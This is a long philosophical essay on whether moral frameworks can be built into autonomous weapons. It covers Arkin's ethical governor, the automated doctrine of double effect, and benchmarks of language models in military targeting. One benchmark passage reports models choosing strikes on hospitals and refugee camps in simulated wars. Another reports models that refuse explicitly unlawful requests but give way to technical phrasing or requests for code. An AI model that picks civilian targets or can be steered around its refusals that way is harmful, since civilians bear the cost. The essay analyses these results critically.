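The frameworks disagree about what the artillery officer has to be sure of, whether she needs to be 80% sure or 99% sure. Some require her to know only that the man belongs to the enemy's army. Others also require her to know why his army is fighting and what he has to do with it. If a machine is to take over her decision, somebody has to decide in advance what it will check and find a source of information for each check.

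Suppose a manufacturer sells the same autonomous weapon to two countries, one of which then invades the other without any justification. Five people come within range of the other side's weapons:

- a conscript advancing with a rifle for the invader
- a soldier defending his country, who is advancing towards the conscript with an identical rifle
- a cook in the invader's army, asleep in a tent
- a civilian engineer who designs the invader's missiles
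- a soldier of the invader who has dropped his weapon

The table gives each framework's answer to whether the enemy's weapon may kill them. "Divided" means that people who accept the framework could disagree.

| Target | Loss by fighting | Responsibility | Agreement | Rule-consequentialist | Act-consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invading conscript | Yes. He is fighting. | Divided. McMahan thinks most such soldiers are liable. Lazar thinks many are not responsible enough. | Yes. He accepted the terms of a soldier's role. | Yes. Armies can't fight without such a permission. | Usually yes, if it helps to stop the invasion and nothing less harmful would. |
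| Defending soldier | Yes. He is fighting too. | No, if he fights by permissible means. | Yes. The terms are the same for both sides. | Yes. Both sides would claim any permission meant for one. | Almost never. His death helps the invasion. |
| Sleeping cook | Divided. He belongs to the army but may endanger nobody. | Divided. He supports the fighting, but perhaps too little. | Divided. The law lets enemies attack him, but lawyers dispute whether they must capture him if they safely can. | Divided. A simple rule permits it. A rule against pointless killing might not. | Rarely. An army can replace a cook. |
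| Missile engineer | Divided. He is dangerous but has not joined the army. | Divided. He may contribute a great deal, but the account's defenders want to protect civilians. | No. The agreement protects civilians. | No. Armies would stretch any exception. | Yes, if it would prevent enough deaths and nothing less harmful would. |
| Soldier without his weapon | No if he is surrendering, yes if he is only running away. | No, unless he will probably fight again and only killing him would prevent it. | No if he is surrendering, yes if he is only running away. | No if he is surrendering. Divided if he is running away. | Rarely. Killing people who give up teaches others not to. |

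The conscript and the defender would look the same on camera. Three of the frameworks treat them alike, but the responsibility account and act consequentialism do not, so no camera, however good, would be enough to apply those two.

### The conscript, the cook and the engineer

The responsibility column needs the most explanation. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) argues that most unjust combatants are liable to be killed even if they never hurt anybody. They go armed into a war zone and would kill rather than let themselves or their comrades die, so it is partly luck if they never kill anyone.

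McMahan also thinks that support troops contribute more than Lazar allows. An aircraft carrier couldn't bring its planes within range without its support crew, and most support troops have trained for combat and will fight if necessary. The point about the carrier is more convincing for a mechanic than for a cook, since pilots can fly without hot meals. But if the invader is likely to send the cook to fight soon, the cook's case is closer to the conscript's.

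McMahan's reasons for sparing civilians don't fit the engineer very well. He points out that one person's vote or taxes make almost no difference to a war. He likens the risk most civilians impose to the risk from ordinary drivers, and the risk most soldiers impose to the risk from a driver who is looking for you and intends to run you over. But the engineer's guidance system might be the reason a missile hits an apartment block. McMahan also notes that killing civilians usually works only by frightening the survivors into giving up, whereas killing the engineer could work by depriving his side of his skills.

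So the engineer may well be liable. The weapon would still need to determine whether his work is finished, because McMahan holds that a person is not liable to be killed if killing him would achieve nothing. It would also need to determine who is near him, because liable civilians usually live among many people who are not liable. A strike on the engineer's home might kill his children.

*Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* states explicitly that, on this account, the defender keeps his right to life only while he fights by permissible means. If he is about to shoot prisoners, the invader's weapon is permitted to stop him. Detecting a rifle on the ground does not settle the last soldier's case, since he may have dropped it to surrender, run faster or pick up a machine gun.

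### Where the information would come from

| Input | Frameworks that need it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of an army | Loss by fighting, agreement, rule-consequentialist | A sensor if fighters wear uniforms; otherwise a commander with good intelligence |
| Present conduct, such as shooting, sleeping or surrendering | All | A sensor, though it can only infer intentions |
| The justice of the war | Responsibility; act-consequentialist, as part of the effects | A commander can supply her government's view, but no neutral authority is there to confirm it |
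| The person's role in the war | Responsibility, act-consequentialist | A commander, sometimes |
| What he believed, and what threats he faced | Responsibility | Usually nobody |
| Which conventions are in force and accepted | Agreement, rule-consequentialist | A commander or her lawyers, before the attack |
| The long-run effects of a rule | Rule-consequentialist | Whoever designs the rule, as a rough forecast |
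| The effects of this killing and of the alternatives | Act-consequentialist; responsibility, for necessity and proportionality | A commander can estimate them, but nobody knows them |

Even the first row's requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) accepts that machine vision can reliably tell people from objects, but denies that a machine can accurately judge whether a person is a combatant, and finds it hard to see how one ever could. That seems too pessimistic about two armies in uniform, because a uniform is a visible pattern. It is more plausible when fighters dress like everyone else, because the difference between a fighter and a farmer may then be a past event rather than anything visible.

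Armies try to fill this gap with records. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) describes how they use people's movements, family ties, payments and biometric data to "put a uniform on the enemy". It cites a report that American forces collected biometric data on over 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011. In such wars, Phillips writes, a person becomes a target because of what he has done, not because he belongs to an army. This resembles the responsibility account, but a record that a man carried explosives doesn't show whether his cause was just or whether somebody had threatened to kill his family.

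Leveringhaus suggests that armies may prefer weapons that target things they can identify more easily, such as tanks and submarines. This makes recognition easier, but the moral problem remains because a tank has a crew, and a weapon that attacks every enemy tank applies a status rule to the people inside.

On the responsibility account, the weapon would need far more than a file. McMahan lists six things that affect whether someone is liable and to how much harm. In the conscript's case they are:

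1. how much wrongful harm to expect unless somebody harms him
2. how much he contributes to it
3. whether it is foreseeable, and whether he contributes intentionally, recklessly or negligently
4. how far he is excused
5. whether other people are more responsible, and by how much
6. how much harming him would reduce the expected harm

A sensor that detects a soldier raising his rifle provides some evidence of his contribution and intentions. A commander may be able to estimate how much stopping him would help. But nobody watching him knows what his officers told him, or how his responsibility compares with that of the sergeant driving him forward. Even assessing his contribution depends on the justice of the war, because the weapon couldn't determine whether the harm was wrongful without first determining whether the people he threatens are in the right.

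Benbaji and Statman's framework requires less knowledge, because on their view a soldier accepts the terms of his role whatever he thinks of them. The commander would have to know which conventions apply, and whether the enemy is a state or a group outside them. But if their critics are right that a coerced conscript hasn't consented, then whether a soldier has consented is as hard to establish as whether he has an excuse.

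A rule consequentialist also needs difficult forecasts, but only while designing the rule. After that, the weapon only has to determine whether the rule applies. An act consequentialist needs a new forecast for every attack. To decide about the engineer, the program would have to forecast how many people his next missile would kill and how soon a colleague could finish it. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) reports James Moor's claim that utilitarianism is "computable" because a program can add up the intensity, duration and certainty of pleasures and pains, but this addition is easier than making the forecasts.

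### A weapon that judges its owner's war

If an invader and a defender bought the same weapon, and its software followed the responsibility account, the weapon should fire for the defender but not for the invader. The invader will not report that its war is unjust, so the software would have to estimate the probability that its owner's war is just and block attacks when that probability is too low.

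McMahan thinks human soldiers have a similar duty. In McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), he argues that the risk of fighting for an unjust cause is high, because wars are rarely just on both sides and sometimes unjust on both. To use invented figures, suppose that in 60 of every 100 wars one side is in the right, and in the other 40 neither is. Then only 60 of the 200 sides, or 30%, have a just cause. The owner's assurance would hardly change this. If every just government says its war is just, and so do 95% of unjust ones, hearing it raises the probability from 30% to about 31%:

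0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31

The software would need better evidence, such as which army crossed the border first. Such evidence often exists, but the weapon's owner may be able to control what the software receives. Experts also disagree about cases such as humanitarian intervention. Developers would have trouble testing the software, too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose military targets, covers the law on conduct in war but deliberately leaves out whether a state was justified in using force.

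If the evidence remains unclear, McMahan (2007), in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*, thinks the moral risk favours refusing to fight. He doesn't expect this to endanger countries with a just cause, because people often mistake unjust wars for just ones but rarely make the opposite mistake. Software might make either mistake, so the same reassurance doesn't apply. An army can still fight if a few soldiers wrongly refuse, but an invaded country could quickly lose the war if every copy of a program wrongly refused at once.

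Bellaby argues more generally that machines with real autonomy would be too unpredictable to use as weapons, because they could reflect on their orders, disagree with them and might ignore them. He distinguishes these from machines that only carry out a program without supervision. But a weapon doesn't need real autonomy to hold its fire. Its designers could give it a fixed lock, for example one that disables it outside its owner's internationally recognised borders, and the owner would know exactly when the lock would stop it from firing.

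Such a lock would be a crude test of whether a war is just. It would stop most invasions, but it would also stop a foreign force from rescuing the Yazidis, and it would let a dictator use the weapon against a justified uprising at home. More complicated locks might be wrong less often, but someone would have to write their rules and decide when they applied. That couldn't be the owner, since an aggressor would write a test that its own war passed.

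One could object that a lock takes decisions about war away from the people entitled to make them. Phillips notes that in the just war tradition, the decision to go to war belongs to political communities. He doubts that weapons that started hostilities on their own could respect this principle. A lock can only prevent attacks, so it could never start a war, but it could stop a country from fighting one that its parliament had approved.

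The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two arguments that would support leaving the decision to the state. David Estlund argues that a state is more likely than an individual soldier to know whether a war is just, and Cheyney Ryan stresses the importance of civilian control of the military. According to the entry, these are real reasons for soldiers to obey, but they are unlikely to regularly outweigh the duty not to kill innocent people. McMahan sets a similar limit by comparing the killing of just combatants to the execution of someone known to be innocent.

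McMahan's argument works well against a government that is in the wrong, but one that is in the right can still object that its citizens' lives would depend on whoever controlled the lock. A small country with a hostile neighbour might reasonably refuse to buy the weapon, even if it never intended to invade anyone.

### What follows from being able to see a uniform

Given these difficulties, most designers would probably choose a rule based on status and visible conduct, and with good reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, weighing lives in war takes an enormous amount of information, and soldiers need a principle they can apply. It also argues that the moral difference behind the ban on targeting civilians is real, but less sharp than the ban makes it.

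A rule isn't morally right just because it's easy to apply. Speed cameras enforce speed limits because they can measure speed but not carelessness, yet careless driving is still wrong below the limit.

Michael Otsuka offers an argument that would close this gap. He starts from a point McMahan accepts, that unjust combatants shouldn't be punished for killing just combatants, and concludes that this immunity gives them a moral right to kill. McMahan seems right to reply that the law is neutral for practical reasons, which would apply even if the killing was wrong.

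He also objects to basing liability on membership of an army, which he compares to the terrorist's belief that somebody is a legitimate target because he is, for example, an Israeli Jew. The comparison is unfair to Benbaji and Statman, who think soldiers accept a role with known terms, which a terrorist's victims haven't done. It is more damaging to anyone who says that wearing a uniform is enough to make someone liable but can't explain why.

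If an army could know how responsible each enemy soldier was, people who support a status rule only because soldiers lack this information would have to reconsider it. Benbaji and Statman could keep the rule, because on their view a conscript's responsibility was never the reason his enemies may kill him. A rule consequentialist might also keep it if she expected armies to falsify the assessments of responsibility.

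### Legal limits outside, stricter tests inside

A designer could combine frameworks when building a weapon. The law would rule out attacks on anyone it protects, and stricter moral tests would also rule out attacks on some of the people the weapon may lawfully attack.

McMahan's view of the laws of war fits this design. An invader who obeys them does less wrong than one who doesn't, but he still wrongs the soldiers he kills.

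The most practical inner test is probably one of threat, like Blum's proposal to spare soldiers who clearly pose little danger. Under this test, the weapon could attack the conscript and the defender, but it would spare the cook unless he was likely to fight soon. The legal boundary would protect the engineer and a surrendering soldier. A sensor and a commander could supply most of the information the weapon needed. Protecting the defender from the invader's weapon would also require a lock based on the justice of the war.

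Alternatively, the inner test could compare consequences. The weapon would select the lawful attack with the lowest expected harm, or hold fire if that was better. It might destroy an empty bridge instead of shooting the men about to cross it. Its forecasts could be badly wrong, but no forecast could lead it to attack the engineer.

A more flexible design would let important reasons override the boundary. Bellaby mentions W. D. Ross's theory as a possible basis for programming. On this theory, we have a duty to avoid harming people unless a stronger duty outweighs it. A weapon built this way could attack the engineer if it calculated that his missiles would kill enough people. Some philosophers would approve of that attack if the calculation was correct. But the weapon would be least restricted where it relied most on uncertain forecasts, and a single exaggerated estimate could remove a civilian's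 protection.

Tests that can only rule out attacks are safer in this respect. When the law permits an attack and a moral test forbids it, holding fire doesn't normally break the laws of war. But these tests can still lead to deaths. Suppose an attack must pass three of them, each of which wrongly blocks 10% of justified attacks, and their errors are independent. Only 0.9³, or about 73%, of justified attacks get through. If the weapon is guarding a village, the blocked 27% could include an attack needed to save it.

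Someone who accepts the responsibility account could still use a weapon that applies only the legal boundary and the threat test, as long as people first decided whether the war was just. The weapon would then need much less information, but the justification for every killing would depend on that decision being correct. If the invader's government wrongly judges its war to be just, its weapon will spare the engineer's counterpart on the other side and shoot the defender, whom the responsibility account protects.

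## Can a moral framework be built into a weapon, and how well has it worked?

A weapon can apply a moral framework only if its designers put the framework into a form a computer can use. They have tried to do this in two ways, by writing explicit rules and by training a model on examples or principles until its behaviour fits them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write the rules down is now part of the field's history. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a component that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. They took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The governor makes four checks:

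1. **Identification.** The sensors supply a label for the target, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. The certainty has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** These come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire. A single applicable prohibition blocks the attack. One of them applies whenever the target is near a cultural landmark.
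3. **Obligations.** At least one order must require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. It isn't enough that the attack would be lawful.
4. **Civilian harm.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least damage and the fewest casualties. It then compares the expected collateral damage with the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.

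For a target of importance 1, the governor allows no collateral damage. It allows a low level for a 2, a medium level for a 3 or 4, and a high level for a 5. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. The governor blocks any attack that fails a check and reports any constraint the attack would have broken. It therefore compares consequences only within the limits set by law.

They tested the governor in a simulator, on a drone programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

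The demonstration showed that a computer can apply such rules, but not that it can determine the facts they depend on. The simulation supplied the identity of the soldiers and the hospital, and Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification a major assumption of their research. People also had to decide how important the convoy was and how many dead taxi passengers would count as "low" damage. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* warns that relying too heavily on such calculations can displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires.

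The framework in the governor protected the soldiers at the funeral only because of where they were standing. If they had buried their comrade in a field across the road, none of the prohibitions in the demonstration would have protected them. Under Blum's proposal to spare soldiers who pose little threat, their being at a funeral would matter even outside a cemetery.

It is unclear what became of the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense meant to use it, and that researchers get little or no feedback on such projects after handing them in.

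### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Arkin claimed only that a robot could behave better in war than human soldiers, not that it would behave perfectly. His reasons included that it wouldn't act out of fear, anger or frustration. He based the comparison on a US Army survey of soldiers' attitudes. *Warfare* cites similar research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

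These figures are alarming, but they measure whether soldiers would report a killing, not how often soldiers kill innocent people. To compare soldiers with machines, we would need to know how often each kills innocent people in similar situations. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone by mistake in 3% of engagements and out of anger in another 1%. A robot that never gets angry but wrongly kills someone by mistake in 5% of engagements would be worse. Nobody has published the real figures for an autonomous weapon that attacks people.

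"Better" here also means better at following the laws of war, and an army can follow those laws while fighting an unjust war. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fight in such a war, but a robot built like Arkin's would have no rule that would make it refuse.

The governor's rules are also only as reliable as the people who control them. Its design lets operators override some constraints, although changing those based on the laws of war requires two people's permission. This is a sensible protection against a rogue operator, but it protects much less against a government that wants to commit a massacre. Without such weapons, that government would have to find many soldiers willing to take part.

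### Proving that a death is a side effect

The doctrine of double effect is a principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. Many people use it to explain why a pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing that some of its neighbours will die, but may not bomb the neighbours to frighten the factory's workers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into conditions that a program can check. An agent may perform an action if:

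1. the action is not forbidden in itself
2. its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, γ
3. the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones
5. the agent would rather not have had to do it.

They left the fifth condition out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances. For the second, let μ(f, y) be the value of effect f at time y. If the action takes place at time t and the program looks ahead as far as time H, the condition is:

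Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [Σ μ(f, y) for effects the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for effects it ends] > γ

The fourth condition is that the bad effect must not be a means to the good one. To test this, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The program approved this, because the two would survive even if there were nobody on the side track. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. The program rejected this, because without that person's body the trolley would not stop. The calculations took a few seconds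 in all.

The test would also rule out shooting the grenade-thrower's wife to distract him, because without her there would be no distraction. It works less well for killing combatants. If we delete an attacker from the description, his victim is safe anyway, so his death seems to count as a side effect. But suppose an innocent man has fainted on a narrow bridge and is blocking an ambulance carrying four dying patients. If we delete him, the ambulance gets across, so his death would also count as a side effect if the ambulance drove over him. Only the first condition could rule this out, and to apply it the programmers must already have decided whom it is forbidden to kill.

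The second condition also leaves a moral judgement to the programmers. For the program to permit a woman to kill three attackers to save herself, they would have to give the attackers' deaths less weight, which means judging for themselves that the attackers are liable to be killed. In the trolley cases, they also had to specify that the program ought to save the two people.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, applied the doctrine to guns that lock themselves. In one simulation, the software took less than a second to prove that a would-be killer's gun must lock. In another, it took three seconds to prove that the police could shoot him to save four officers. The software was given premises about the shooter's intentions, which would be the hardest thing to establish with a real weapon. The result also depends on who the aggressor is,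 because the numbers are the same when an invader kills one defender to save four comrades.

The 2017 program could not handle uncertainty, so a proof that the police may shoot a man is no help if he might be the wrong man. A follow-up, *Strength Factors* (2017), proposed a way to add uncertainty to this kind of logic.

### What has a trained model learned?

Developers of large language models mostly rely on training instead of writing moral rules as code. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. Alternatively, they give the model written principles, have it use them to criticise and revise its answers, and train it on the revisions. The model can then respond to situations nobody described in advance, which the governor could not do.

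The disadvantage of training a model on examples is that nobody can look up which rule it follows. Suppose an army trains a model on 10,000 examples in which every lawful target wears a uniform and carries a rifle, and everyone else does neither. The model might have learned to approve attacks on people in uniform, on people with rifles or only on people with both. All three rules fit the examples, but only the first would allow an attack on a uniformed cook asleep in his tent without a rifle. Developers have to test the model on cases like this to find out how it handles them, and there will always be cases they didn't think of.

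A model's norms also depend on who rated its answers. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that human feedback can vary widely with the raters' backgrounds. If one developer used retired infantry officers as raters and another used human rights lawyers, their models might well treat the cook differently, although both developers could truthfully say that their model had learned the laws of war.

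We could ask the model for its reasons, but then we would depend on its answer being accurate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Under the doctrine of double effect, only the other car's action is permissible, but nobody could tell this from watching the cars. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify whether a complete black box complies with the doctrine.

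### Testing language models on the laws of war

The simplest test is to ask a model for something unlawful. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that explicitly violated humanitarian law. Most of the models refused, and a standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations. But requests that used technical language or asked for code exposed weaknesses. This matters for weapons because military software is more likely to receive coordinates and a target category than an explicitly unlawful request.

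*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested what models do when nobody asks them to break the law. In each of its 90 simulations, copies of the same model ran six fictional countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | 95% confidence interval |
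|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 |

Depending on the model, between 17% and 67% of the simulations included at least one such strike. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the war went on. The average number of civilian deaths assigned to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

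A simulation could include up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets less than 2% of the time. That isn't very reassuring, because one of those targets could be a hospital. The intervals are wide, and the only statistically clear difference is between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. All three models are also old, and none was adapted for military use. We therefore can't infer from these figures how a current military system would behave, but they do show that a model can refuse to help with a war crime when asked and still choose one from a list of actions.

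*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on more realistic cases. Its 136 scenarios came from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and experts in military law marked which legal constraints applied. The best commercial models mostly complied with the law, but small models designed to run on portable hardware had violation rates approaching 70%. Compressing the models to save memory made them much worse, as did removing information from the scenarios. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

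The result for small models is probably the most important for autonomous weapons. A headquarters can use the largest model available, but a cheap drone that has lost its radio link has to rely on a model small enough to run on board. The drone would also have less time for the explicit reasoning that helped.

Li and colleagues scored whether a model complied with a constraint separately from whether it mentioned the constraint. The distinction is useful because a model may spare a hospital only because it ranks a bridge as the better target, not because the hospital is protected. A model may also be able to apply a norm but fail to do so without a reminder. Tech Policy Press' *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* reports that models performed measurably worse on that policy framework's norms when the prompt didn't use its language.

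All of these studies test compliance with law or policy. They provide no evidence that a model can judge whether a conscript is responsible for an unjust threat.

### AI-supported targeting in recent wars

Most military AI helps people choose targets instead of attacking on its own. Geairon (2026) writes in *Deciding under algorithms* that armies now use it mainly for planning and targeting before they use force, and for evaluating the effects of attacks. The US projects listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* fit this description. In Thunderforge, for example, a 2025 project, language models draft operational plans and test them in simulated wars under human oversight.

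In principle, the moral framework is then still the commander's. But Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that AI systems are already causing deaths in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran without adequate governance. They think human oversight often exists only in name, partly because people trust a computer's recommendations too readily (automation bias). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which draws on the organization's earlier work on digital tools in Gaza, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they are testing it.

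How much a human check helps depends on how often it catches mistakes. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If the officers reviewing them catch half the errors, 50 wrong targets remain. If they have a minute for each target and catch one error in ten, 90 remain, even though a person has approved every attack. *Testing the Limits* argues for evaluating the whole system, including the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work, because a model that does acceptably on a benchmark may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs.

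It is much harder to say what role AI played in a particular attack. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) analyses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in light of the problems with AI targeting systems. To know whether software was at fault in such a case, we would need records of what it recommended, what data it had and what the people who approved the strike checked. Without those records, we can't conclude that AI caused a given mistake just because it was used in the war, and an army can't show that its software works by pointing to the attacks that went well.

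### Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

Some philosophers think it is misguided to try to build a moral framework into a weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains, their objection assumes that an autonomous weapon would have to be programmed to replicate that judgement. If nobody can write such a program, the weapon will make moral mistakes even when it has the facts right.

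The governor's cemetery rule shows why this is plausible. As written, it would protect a mortar crew firing from among the graves. We could add an exception for people who are shooting, but that might need its own exception for a wounded man firing a flare to call for help. Purves and colleagues point out that the objection doesn't depend on an unusual moral theory. Even rule consequentialists such as Brad Hooker accept that it can take imagination and judgement to see whether a rule applies.

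MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes almost the opposite view. He defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce law, by implication including the law of war, and claims that the values behind the rule of law require it. One attraction is consistency, since a machine could apply the same rule without being swayed by hatred of the enemy. But it would apply a bad rule just as consistently, such as one that always protected mortar crews in cemeteries.

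Trained models weaken the objection because they don't need a complete list of moral rules. They may learn distinctions that nobody could state, as people do. But it is harder to inspect a model to find out which distinctions it has learned, so designers have to choose between more flexible models and rules that are easier to inspect but too crude.

Even if the objection is right, a weapon could still follow rules that prevent attacks. A rule against bombing hospitals can save lives without capturing the whole of morality, provided that someone with judgement has to approve the attacks it allows. Purves and colleagues also accept that their objections could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They concede that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in that respect than an ordinary one.

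### The program that no program can check

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) offer a mathematical argument based on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can do this correctly in every case.

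Suppose a program A could always tell correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program B that takes any program's code and uses A to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. B runs forever if A answers yes and stops if A answers no. If we then run B on its own code, it must run forever if it stops, and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so A can't exist.

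Englert and colleagues apply this to a railway. An engineer with a criminal past has written new software for a set of points, and she hands over the complete code. A robot must detain her if any input could make the software send a trolley into a group of workers, and otherwise let her go. The code determines which choice is right, but no robot can choose correctly for every program she might have written.

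This is true even if she guarantees that her software always finishes quickly. For any program P, she could write software that runs P for as many steps as the input has digits, switches the points if P has stopped by then, and finishes. Some input will switch the points if and only if P eventually stops. A robot that could always predict whether some input would switch the points could therefore solve the halting problem.

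In the military version, drones land on driverless vehicles and inspect the autopilots' code. The drones are to use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. The theorem shows that no drone could always get this right.

However, the theorem is about what an arbitrary program will do, so it doesn't show that a weapon can't detect whether a soldier has raised his hands. Englert and colleagues admit that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. They also make no claim about whether a human guard could do better, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a human to a machine. They worry that a government might excuse a massacre by calling it a mathematically unavoidable error. That would be a bad excuse, because no one has to build a weapon that fires in uncertain cases.

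Their own recommendations suggest a way round the problem. They want manufacturers to specify what the software should do and to supply a proof, checkable by computer, that it does so. An inspector doesn't have to decide whether every possible program is safe if she can reject any program that comes without a proof. Engineers could probably prove that the governor never releases a bomb while one of its prohibitions applies. To prove that a weapon never fires at a surrendering soldier, they would first need a mathematical definition of how surrender appears in camera images, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one.

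## Does it wrong combatants to be killed by a machine's decision?

Suppose the artillery officer sends an autonomous weapon to search a road behind the front for enemy fuel trucks, and it works as intended. It finds the driver, identifies him correctly and kills him with a missile. Suppose also that he is liable to be killed, because he knowingly supplies an unjust invasion and nothing less harmful would stop the fuel. If the officer had watched him on her screen and fired the same missile herself, she would not have wronged him. Some philosophers think that sending the weapon still wrongs him, because no person decided that he should die.

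Anyone who makes this objection has to say how it applies to older weapons. A gunner who shells a crossroads doesn't know who is driving through it, and a soldier who lays a mine may be asleep when someone steps on it.

### Respect for the enemy

Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, starts from Nagel's principle that we must justify treating someone as an enemy by something about that person. Nagel adds that whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

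1. We may kill someone in war only if we keep up a relation of respect with him, which means recognising his humanity and the facts that make him a legitimate target.
2. Only moral agents can have such a relation.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no moral agent decides whether he should live or die.
4. So the killing fails to respect him, however accurate the weapon is.

Sparrow recognises that the third step is open to question because it treats the robot as the killer. We could say instead that the officer kills the driver and that the robot is her means of doing it. She doesn't know whom it will find, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows whom he will kill either. With a mine, nobody could know, because the victim is whoever happens to come along. If using these weapons is compatible with respect for the people they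 kill, using the robot should be too. Sparrow notes that the comparison could also make people more uneasy about mines and missiles.

Nagel's principle may not count against an accurate machine. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that Nagel was mainly concerned with why the victim becomes a target. A weapon that attacks the driver because he is supplying an army responds to something he chose to do, whereas a weapon that attacks everyone in the area does not.

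Sparrow therefore offers a second argument, based on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt for him. Societies differ on what counts as mutilation, but we still have to respect our own society's conventions. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes this to mean that most people think using robots this way treats the enemy like vermin.

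But people might be hostile because they expect the robots to make mistakes. To find out whether they object to the lack of respect, one would have to ask them about a robot that makes no mistakes. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, say the supposed contrast between robots and accepted weapons is illusory.

Conventions also change. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) observe that hardly anyone now considers artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face, and they expect people to get used to robots too. Familiarity doesn't prove that a practice is respectful, since crowds once got used to public executions. But if the disrespect comes only from convention, it should disappear when the convention changes.

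### A permission given only to people

Skerker and his co-authors think the driver's complaint is about who received permission to kill him. Like Benbaji and Statman, they believe soldiers on both sides may kill each other. But they think soldiers cede one particular claim to particular people rather than waive the right to life, because a complete waiver would let anybody kill them.

Their argument starts from a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist must put up with the police of the country she is visiting, who don't wrong her when they detain her by the proper procedures. Similarly, soldiers give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and obey the rules of war, and in return they get the same permission to attack.

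However, people can cede such a claim only to someone who can have duties. According to Skerker and colleagues, having duties requires understanding moral rules as moral and appreciating the value of human life. They doubt that a machine could do this without a life of its own to lose or projects it cares about. The officer also cannot pass her permission on to the machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her papers may not send them to another firm.

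This argument does distinguish autonomous weapons from missiles and artillery. When a soldier fires a gun, the soldier, not the gun, selects the target. Even a missile officer in a submarine, who is in little danger, can think about what he is doing. He also knows that his own side is vulnerable to attack, but the argument depends mainly on his capacity for moral judgement, not on equal risk. A mine would presumably count as an instrument of whoever laid it.

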